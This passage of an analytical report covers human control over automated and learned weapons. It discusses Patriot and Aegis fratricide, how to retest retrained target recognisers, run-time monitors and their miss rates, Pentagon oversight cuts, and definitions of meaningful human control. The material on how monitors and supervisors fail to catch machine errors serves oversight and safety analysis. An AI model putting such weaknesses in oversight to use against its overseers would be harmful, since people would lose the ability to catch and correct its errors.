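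Soldiers' views partly support him. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* and had them rank eight problems by potential harm to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, and automation bias seventh. Warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small for firm comparisons, but the pattern suggests that people need to know a system well before they see how it could mislead them.

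### More human control at sea

The task force's call for more operator control makes sense against aircraft, which usually leave time for it. It is less convincing against ballistic missiles, and the Navy's experience suggests that more control is not enough in either case. CSET describes Aegis crews as more inclined than Patriot crews to rely on human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew of the Vincennes still shot down an airliner that Aegis had identified correctly.

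In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first aircraft, since the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but the ship's crew had also targeted a third aircraft.

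U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Texas Standard reported that the ship had the latest version of Aegis. Neither the Navy's summary nor Air Force Times gives the engagement mode, so the incident is poor evidence about automation. It is better evidence that the power to stop an attack only helps if somebody realises the attack should be stopped.

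### Supervisors who can permit more

The Defense Science Board was more hopeful about supervision in its 2016 study. Under its scheme, a person on the loop can let the machine act outside its designed limits or the situation it was intended for, while a person in the loop would refuse such actions.

This extra freedom could be valuable. If designers had limited a ship's gun to missiles and a swarm of small drones attacked, a supervisor might reasonably let the gun fire at the drones.

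But the supervisor has to know that the machine has reached a limit. In 2003, the Army was using logic from a nuclear-war system in airspace full of friendly aircraft, conditions far from those it was designed for. The system kept operating without warning the crews of this, and no supervisor weighed the risk and accepted it that night. The Board recognised this problem in general terms and wanted machines to report when they were leaving, or about to leave, the conditions they were designed for. Without such a report, a supervisor on the loop permits unusual actions by doing nothing.

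### When the classifier has learned

Engineers could at least trace the Tornado error to a rule. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and engineers could tighten them. Instructors could also teach crews that the software may mistake an aircraft coming in to land for a missile.

A learned classifier would have no criterion that engineers could tighten. They could add examples of descending Tornado jets to the training data and retrain the model, but they still would not know what else it might mistake for a missile.

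Learned classifiers also make the supervisor's job harder. Software that goes by speed and flight path will confuse things with similar speeds and flight paths, and an experienced operator can learn to expect that. A learned classifier might label an airliner a missile because of some detail in the radar echo that was common in its training recordings of missiles. Both mistakes would produce the same missile icon and leave the supervisor the same 25 seconds, but ARI points out that the learned classifier's failures come without the warning signs that operators of older software learned to recognise.

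A learned classifier may still make fewer mistakes, and that could be enough to justify it. Suppose the old software makes ten errors a year and supervisors catch eight, while the learned classifier makes four and supervisors catch one. The classifier is much more accurate, but three errors get through instead of two. A classifier that made only two errors a year would be at least as safe as the old software even if supervisors caught neither.

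Some would go further and remove the person. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop can make results worse at the speeds of ship self-defence. Hawley partly agrees, because operators who distrust the automation and interfere too much could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack. But Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, summarises a study of 28 air defence systems which found that decades of automation had gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force. The argument for removing the person is strongest for a ship under missile attack with no other aircraft nearby, and much weaker near a busy air base, where most of the tracks are friendly.

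When a supervisor has time to step in, evidence that does not come from the classifier probably helps most. The 2005 task force recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and better data sharing between air defence systems. A supervisor who sees a "missile" flying down a return corridor can hold fire within seconds, without understanding why the software chose that label. These checks can fail. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF was broken, and the Gettysburg's crew wrongly believed that IFF and the data link to other units were working. The supervisor's screen therefore also needs to show when a check is unavailable.

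## Testing and re-approving a system that changes

A supervisor who lets a weapon fire and a reviewer who approves a recommended target both rely on beliefs about how the machine behaves, and those beliefs usually come from tests that other people ran. An operator who does not know how often a drone mistakes tractors for tanks will not know when to abort, even with a working abort button. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET said that human control over a military AI system requires "robustly understanding a system's operating boundaries" through development, testing and training.

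Test results describe only the version tested. If developers later retrain the recogniser, someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat and who must approve the result.

### From the 2016 study to the current rules

In 2016 the Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon's methods were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Such software's behaviour changes as it takes in more data and can depend on the order in which the data arrives, so no one can test it exhaustively. The Board also criticised the strict separation between developmental testing, which checks a system against its specification, and operational testing, which checks whether troops can use it in realistic conditions. The Board thought adaptive software was better suited to the approach of commercial developers, who released software in small increments and tested between releases.

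It recommended that the Pentagon's test offices develop new methods for software that learns, allowing for a "correct answer" that changes with context and experience. It also recommended testing throughout the system's life. Testers would start early, test again after every change, include jamming and cyber attacks, and add the results of live trials to their datasets.

The Board suggested trying this out on logistics software, because experts can quickly judge a delivery plan and users can return to the previous version if they dislike the new one. This reasoning applies only partly to weapons. Several delivery plans may be equally good, but the correct label for a tractor stays the same whatever the software has learned. A recogniser is therefore easier to score, provided someone knows what each object really was. Returning to the previous version is less of a safeguard for weapons, because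 it does not undo a strike.

A 2023 National Academies study of how the Air Force tests AI recommended that the service put a general or senior civilian in charge of championing the work. The Pentagon's weapons directive, reissued the same year, adopted some of the Board's approach. The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. It also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. Meeting both requirements is possible only if retesting is quick as well.

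The directive's most detailed instructions suit older software better than learned software. They call for extra tests when a weapon gains a new "operating state", and possibly for new tests of the whole system when the permitted moves between states change. The hypothetical drone might have states such as searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its recogniser changes which objects make the drone switch from searching to tracking, but adds no new states or moves between them, so only the general rule about "any further changes" clearly applies.

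### What 300 trials can show

Suppose testers show the drone's recogniser 300 objects that are not armoured vehicles, and it labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. When a test has no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

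Even a false-report rate of 1% can be too high. In the rear area where one vehicle in a hundred was a tank, a recogniser needed a rate of about 0.45% to make its alerts as reliable as they were near the front. To support that figure, testers would have to show it about 665 vehicles other than tanks, and it would have to report none of them as a tank.

The test is also hard on good software:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
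|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A recogniser that fails half as often as the limit allows will still fail the test nearly four times in five. Testers can permit a few failures and run more trials, but the test takes longer.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 images are frames from videos of ten tractors, the test is closer to ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble the field. If 270 of the objects are on summer farmland and 30 are in snow, a test without failures is still compatible with a failure rate of more than 9% in snow.

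If no test results carry over from the old version, each retrained version needs its own 300 trials, and ten updates a year need 3,000. If a trial means running the software on a fresh, labelled image, the computing takes minutes and most of the work is collecting the images. But if a trial means flying the drone over real vehicles, 3,000 trials take 600 days at five flights a day.

Frequent updates also give bad software more chances to pass testing by luck. Suppose developers submit ten versions in a year, all with a true failure rate of 1%. If each has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

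If a drone learns in use, testers might never get more than one trial of the same version. A drone that adjusts itself after every vehicle could go through 300 trials as up to 300 different versions. Testers could instead treat a whole mission as one trial, starting each mission with the same software and letting it learn. After 300 missions without a failure, they could estimate that fewer than about 1% of missions would fail, provided those missions present similar things in a similar mix of sequences. That estimate would not cover an enemy who deliberately mis-trains the drone unless the testers had thought to include one.

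### Ways to shorten a retest

Testers can save time by assuming that some of what they knew about the old version is still true of the new one. How much time they can safely save depends on what they assume.

The quickest method is a regression set, a collection of stored cases that testers rerun after each change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Running a thousand images takes minutes. The method works only if new mistakes appear in the kinds of case the set contains. In Shaya's experiment, the update that taught a network to recognise 30 vehicle types from a new angle made it worse at recognising ten others, and testers would have noticed only if they had stored images of those ten from the new angle. Developers who see the same set too often may also tune the software to it, so testers need to keep some cases secret and replace them.

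Simulation can supply thousands of cases that would be slow or dangerous to stage. The Board wanted testers to simulate widely and then check the extremes in live trials, and it cited Israel Aerospace Industries as having gathered statistics on its systems' behaviour this way. It also found that some Pentagon programmes built models to help choose a design, then failed to update them as the design changed. Testing a recogniser in simulation depends on the artificial images containing whatever the network responds to. If the network identifies vehicles partly by the soil, a simulator that puts the same soil under everything will not reveal that.

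A new version can also run beside the old one without being able to act. The Board described a second processor on some systems, including Aegis, that lets operators see the effect of a new function before it is added to the working system. The drone would keep using the old recogniser while the new one labelled the same video. If the two disagreed about 60 of 5,000 objects, people could check those 60 in an afternoon, but they would not find the objects that both versions got wrong.

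Run-time monitors check the machine while it operates. The Board described one design in which a robot carries a simulator that runs each incoming command before the robot carries it out and confirms that the outcome stays within a set of rules. Such a monitor can reliably stop the drone from firing outside its approved area, because position and time are easy to measure. But it cannot tell that the drone has mistaken a tractor for a tank unless it has other evidence, such as data from a second sensor.

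Testers should multiply the recogniser's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate only after measuring the monitor on enough of the new recogniser's failures. A monitor that was good at catching the old version's mistakes may miss the new ones. If the recogniser fails 1% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, only 0.1% get past both. To support a claim that it catches at least 90%, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 failures in testing.

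Bounded updates limit what can change. The Board recommended designing software in modules, so that developers could make small upgrades without retesting the whole system. A change to the drone's route planner might then leave the recogniser's test results valid. This mostly doesn't work inside the recogniser, because the same parameters help to label both tanks and tractors. A bound on the recogniser's outputs is more realistic. For example, the army could reject any version that reports more than a fixed number of the stored tractors, although this again relies on the regression set and its assumption.

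For an urgent update, such as one for tanks covered in tyres, it seems sensible for developers to run the regression set, compare both versions on the previous day's video, and then allow the new version only in areas with few civilian vehicles until more results come in. These checks would give much weaker evidence than 300 fresh trials, but far better evidence than a test on tanks alone.

### The office that decides what to retest

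The directive leaves many of these choices to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes that build weapons. The director sets standards for testing changes after the first operational tests, and decides which changes need extra tests and what data military units must collect in the field.

The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The armed services also have their own test teams.

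The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the effects a year later. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they were covering more weapons, often outside their own fields, and that they lacked some expertise in electronic warfare. The GAO identified a risk that faults would go undetected, but it found no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

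These cuts matter more for software that changes than for a weapon that stays the same. A small office can test a new missile thoroughly once, but it would struggle to decide whether every software update needs a new trial. If each of the 173 programmes updated its software ten times a year, the office would have to make about seven such decisions every working day. Most programmes will not update learned software that often, but those that do will probably have to judge most of their own changes.

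Outsiders can no longer follow the results either. The office removed its annual reports from public view in 2026, and reading them now requires a Pentagon identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That is a reasonable concern about detailed faults, but it does not explain why the office could not publish a shorter version.

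A revision of the directive may also reduce testing. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days. In a letter, Senator Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Gallego warned that an enemy might provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons to make allies stop allowing American forces on their territory.

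### When an update makes a new weapon

Legal review is separate from testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. States carry out these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's own rules require legal reviews, including for the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

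The lawyers ask, among other things, whether forces can aim the weapon at a specific military target or it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. For a bomb, the answer depends on factors such as its guidance and blast, which change little from year to year. If a weapon finds its own targets, the answer also depends on how often its recogniser mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and retraining can quickly change that rate.

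Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function. Lawyers could apply this to software in at least three ways. They could treat any change to the parameters as a modification, but then they would have to review every retraining, including updates that alter almost nothing. They could consider only the weapon's intended use, in which case almost no retraining would count as a modification. Or they could consider the weapon's measured effects, as US Army rules partly do.

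The third approach is the best, but it makes the legal question depend on the tests. No treaty gives a maximum error rate, so the first review would have to set limits, such as a maximum rate of false reports for each type of terrain. The original approval would cover later updates unless they exceeded those limits, in which case they would need a new legal review.

The directive's rule for repeating senior approval has a similar gap. A modified autonomous weapon needs new approval if it "substantially" differs from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and so falls outside what the officials approved. A programme's managers could argue that retraining changes only the algorithm's parameters. Yet tyres on tanks are plainly an enemy countermeasure, so an update to deal with them might need new approval even if it barely altered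 the recogniser. Whether an update needs new approval depends largely on how broadly the first approval was written.

### The counter-drone memo

The question could arise under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, which covers weapons and other equipment that protect American bases and infrastructure against small drones. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a service may not redo a weapons safety review that already covers the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a "material change" has created a new risk.

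ExecutiveGov reports that approval authorities must use test results and risk measures that another service or agency has already cleared. There is a good case for this rule. If the Army has already established that a net-firing interceptor will not explode in storage, the Navy gains little by checking again, and a base under drone surveillance has to wait while it does.

The memo's reported terms leave unclear whether retraining counts as a material change. Suppose an interceptor at a desert base uses a learned recogniser to tell drones from birds and light aircraft, and its developers retrain it on images of a new kind of drone. If "configuration" includes the recogniser's parameters, this is a different configuration and the ban on repeat reviews does not apply. If it means only the hardware and the named software product, the configuration is the same, and a second review is allowed only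 if the change is already known to have created a new risk, which it might take that review to discover.

Moving the interceptor causes a similar problem, even without retraining. At a base on the coast of Alaska, the system and its configuration would be identical, but the sky would contain seagulls and floatplanes, which the desert tests never included. Reviewers could fairly call this a different use case, but they could also classify both as "defence of a base against small drones" and rely on the desert results.

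The memo's incentives favour the narrower reading of "material change". Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported corrections change which lawyers handle the paperwork but not the rule on repeat reviews.

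Other parts of the policy leave room for caution. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and they could insist that this include test results for the current version. Officials can grant temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, which would suit a retrained recogniser well. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and its reported terms do not cancel the directive's requirement to test changes.

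The simplest repair would be to define "configuration" to include the exact parameters, and to treat retraining as a material change until a short, standard retest shows otherwise. The task force is well placed to run this retest. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will store technical data and shared hazard assessments for the whole department. It could also store a common regression set that includes seagulls and floatplanes.

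### Monitoring after fielding

No retest covers everything a system will meet, so armed forces also need to monitor how it performs in service. For autonomous weapons that go through senior review, the Department of Defense requires officials to verify before fielding that someone is in place to notice changes in the environment, the incoming data or the way units use the weapon. Some of this monitoring is easy to automate, such as recording that a drone is now filming from a lower altitude than in its tests. It is much harder to find out how many of the objects reported as tanks were actually tanks.

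A second GAO audit in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, reviews how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten projects, which included software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Three of the ten said they did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring.

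Ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. The answers are still a concern, because developers have to build in much of what monitoring needs, such as storage for images and a way to transmit them, and adding these to a finished drone is expensive.

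A "don't know" answer is more serious for some projects than for others. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are not a formal instruction. They may be the only guidance on monitoring for a tool that sorts surveillance video. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the directive requires monitoring, so an official who does not know about it may be neglecting a legal or safety duty as well as good practice.

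The Pentagon has few staff who could explain the difference. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the division's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

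In January 2026 Hegseth defended the faster pace, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". An army that fields a mediocre recogniser early may save lives. It may also learn more from a month of real use than from a year on a test range, but it learns only if someone records the recogniser's errors and passes them to the developers before the next update.

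## Meaningful human control: what it requires

Testing can show how a weapon is likely to behave, but not how much control people ought to have over it. Governments broadly agree that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force, according to a 2016 talk by the head of the Red Cross's arms unit, reported in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*. They disagree on how much control is enough, and much of that argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control".

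### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group with coining the phrase. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, cite an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on future warfare.

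The group Article 36 saw a contradiction in the British government's position. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such a drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 wanted the government to spell out what it meant by control. The group argued that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not enough.

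It called for control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system has suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

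*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016) reduces the case for such control to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

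*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second premise with the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so the person fires every shot without making any decision about it. The reports of reviewers approving names in 20 seconds caused alarm because the reviewers seemed close to that position.

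### What the people in charge must know

Roff and Moyes set out four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology, and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and timely intervention is possible afterwards.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

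The third element is less strict than it sounds. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

The law of war places duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make a legal judgement about every attack. In their view, that person has to be at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so a general's order for the whole campaign does not count. They also hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

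This depends on what counts as one attack, which Roff and Moyes concede nobody has defined in practical terms. An attack can include several strikes on several objects. If every strike across a district in one afternoon counts as a single attack, one decision at launch covers them all. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will encourage militaries to stretch the term in this way, and they see a separate requirement for human control as a way to prevent this.

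Horowitz and Scharre begin with the weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. From cases like this they derive three components:

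- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people have effective control over its use.

A weapon can meet this standard even if no one can recall it. Horowitz and Scharre accept "fire and forget" missiles because trained operators understand how those missiles behave and where they fail.

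### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approach the question through moral responsibility. They adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process does not respond to reasons if, for example, someone sees a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but is unable to do it because of a severe fear of open spaces.

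Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it together as a decision-making process, and set two conditions for control over it. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be one that would have acted differently if the facts had been different, so a record of correct results is not enough.

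They illustrate this with a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect snow. It was right about wolves in snow, but would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Shaya's radar networks, which identified vehicles partly by the ground around them, had a similar fault. A drone with such a recogniser could destroy ten tanks in a row and still fail the tracking condition if it would also have fired at a tractor on the same soil.

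The second condition, tracing, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on collision-avoidance software in an emergency should have checked beforehand, or had someone else check, that the system allows pilots to do what they ought to do. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, the designers may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make such checks possible.

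Tracking is a demanding standard for software and is necessary for acceptable use, but it does not guarantee good behaviour. A weapon can faithfully follow the reasons of someone with terrible aims.

### Control through the targeting process

A pilot who bombs a fixed target on a prepared list has usually not chosen it. Analysts found it, lawyers reviewed it and a commander approved it. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) uses crewed missions to question whether an operator who directly controls a weapon has the meaningful control people assume. If the pilot alone does not have meaningful control, it seems odd to demand that a drone operator alone should have it.

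One approach locates human control in the whole targeting process, which Ekelhof wants to put at the centre of any analysis. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations states could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. Under this approach, control is the combined effect of many decisions, including those about the commander's objectives, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm.

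Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that meaningful human control is the best way to describe the human role. In Ekelhof's view, an abstract concept is of little use if it ignores the conditions in which armed forces have to apply it.

### Rules for each use, and limits on every use

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for one formula is a mistake, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would forbid a ship's defences against missiles. They propose a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets the human's role on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

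1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets by following goals that people set earlier, and nobody is involved after that.

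The default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on every exception. Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners have already chosen and mapped, or in places such as the high seas or deserts if no civilians are present. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defensive weapons like Phalanx. Level 5 is ruled out unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the operator in effect chooses the target. Because each level applies to a particular use, the scheme avoids much of the Defense Science Board's objection to rating a whole machine with one number.

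Amoroso and Tamburrini treat learned decision-making, swarming and loitering (circling an area in search of targets) as strong reasons to stay at level 1 or 2, because all three can make a weapon less predictable. They also require the machine to give reasons its operator can understand, though they acknowledge that deep neural networks mostly cannot do this.

British experience gives some support for caution about letting a weapon search an area by itself. The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile originally had only one mode, in which it searched for targets inside a box the operator had drawn. This mode conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

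The Red Cross proposes more direct limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. For the hypothetical drone, a commander might allow attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley for three hours, with no more than two missiles.

### One drone, frozen and then retrained

One version of the invented drone strikes any armoured vehicle it recognises, while an operator watches and can call off an attack. Its recogniser is frozen, and testers have measured its errors over similar farmland. The enemy then starts covering its tanks with tyres. Developers retrain the recogniser overnight and test it only on tanks.

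| Account | Frozen recogniser | Retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Information, action, accountability (2013) | Fails on action if each vehicle is a separate attack | The operator's information is also out of date |
| Four elements (2016) | Predictable over this farmland, but not transparent, and each new attack needs an order | No longer known to be predictable |
| Three components (2015) | Can pass if the operator has time to judge each vehicle | Fails until testers measure the new errors and operators learn about them |
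| Tracking and tracing (2018) | Depends on whether it responds to vehicles or to soil | Someone has to check again, and answer for the update |
| Targeting process | Can pass if planners use the measured error rates | Planners are using the old version's error rates |
| If-then rules | Fails, because a person must choose each target | Fails for the same reason |
| Limits on use | Can pass if the limits are tight enough | Limits on time, area and number of missiles still hold |

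Having the operator approve each strike would satisfy the 2013 demand for action and the 2016 demand for an order, but not the if-then rules, because approving the program's choice is only level 3 and the drone is looking for unplanned targets where farmers may be working. To satisfy them, the drone would have to show the operator several candidates to choose from. That may be a smaller improvement than it sounds, since the recogniser would still determine which vehicles are listed.

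The if-then rules produce the same result after retraining because any learning by the software triggers them, whenever it occurred. This makes them robust, but they can't help determine how dangerous a particular update is. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow exceptions for specific weapon models, which leaves open whether a retrained version is still the same model.

Most of the other accounts require people to predict what the machine will do. This requirement is explicit in the four elements of 2016 and implicit in the three components, because operators cannot make informed decisions about a weapon without knowing what errors it makes. Planners also need to predict its behaviour to estimate civilian harm. Tracking requires the even harder task of predicting how the recogniser would classify vehicles and backgrounds it has not yet processed. After retraining, none of these conditions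 can be assumed to hold until people have tested the new version and passed on the results.

Limits on time, area and scale work even when the prediction is poor. Suppose the drone's search area contains 30 vehicles that are not armoured, and the old recogniser wrongly reports 2% of them as armoured, an average of 0.6 false reports. If the new version's rate could be as high as 6%, the average could rise to 1.8. A commander who does not know the new rate can cut the search area to a third, leaving about ten such vehicles, and bring the average back to at most 0.6. Because the drone carries only two missiles, it also cannot make more than two wrong strikes, however many false reports there are.

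A limit on the type of target differs from limits on time, area and scale because the drone applies it through the recogniser. "Armoured vehicles only" restricts the drone to whatever the new version classifies as armoured. Tight limits on time, area and scale reduce the damage that a bad recogniser can do, but they do not make any one strike more likely to be correct. A limit of two targets, for example, does not protect a farmer whose tractor is selected as one of them.

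Roff and Moyes note that commanders are less able to predict what a weapon will do if it operates over a wider area, for longer or in more complex surroundings. Keeping the area small and the flight short makes it more likely that conditions will still resemble those of the tests. For a frequently retrained recogniser, it would be sensible to start each new version with narrow limits and widen them as results come in.

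### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames much of the deadlock in the UN talks on the word "meaningful". Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises a degree of control by coding part of the targeting software years before an attack. Holland Michel also considers the term too passive, because an operator could have an off switch, a clear chain of command and every other means of control without having to use any of them.

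Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to bad policy. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard useless and possibly harmful unless refined, but still wants states to adopt it, with a three-factor test.

Defenders reply that the vagueness was deliberate. Article 36 (2016) says it always presented the phrase as an approach for structuring debate. Roff and Moyes describe "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out together what control requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the ambiguity helped states with different positions to discuss the subject at all. This was a good answer in 2013, but it is weaker after more than a decade of talks, because a phrase that everyone can accept may also hide their disagreement.

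But the objection applies to the phrase more than to the accounts of it, which are specific enough to lead to different conclusions about the same drone. The accounts also have a fair amount in common. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which argues for replacing the concept, lists four elements that earlier reviews found in existing definitions: trained and informed operators, an effective way to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. Governments have definitions to choose from, but their interests differ, and, as Roff and Moyes point out, how much of each element is enough is a political choice.

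Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control", in which the user would be present, conscious and undistracted, and would decide by deliberate judgement. The weapon's interface might block an attack until the user had checked other sources for signs of civilians nearby. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive, and whether the user had trusted or dismissed the machine without thinking.

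Those questions would be useful in an inquiry, and the forced check is a good idea. But "mindful" is not obviously easier to measure than "meaningful", and a fully attentive operator can still be wrong about the machine. After an update, for example, an operator may check carefully for the old version's mistakes and miss the new ones. Holland Michel also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which makes the standard hard to apply to a Patriot crew with 25 seconds to decide.

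### Do strict versions ask for the impossible?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed a demanding standard. Commanders would need a complete picture of the place they were attacking, and would have to notice and respond to any changes since they planned the attack. They would have to think actively about the attack and have enough time to do so. Someone would also have to be able to suspend or abort it quickly.

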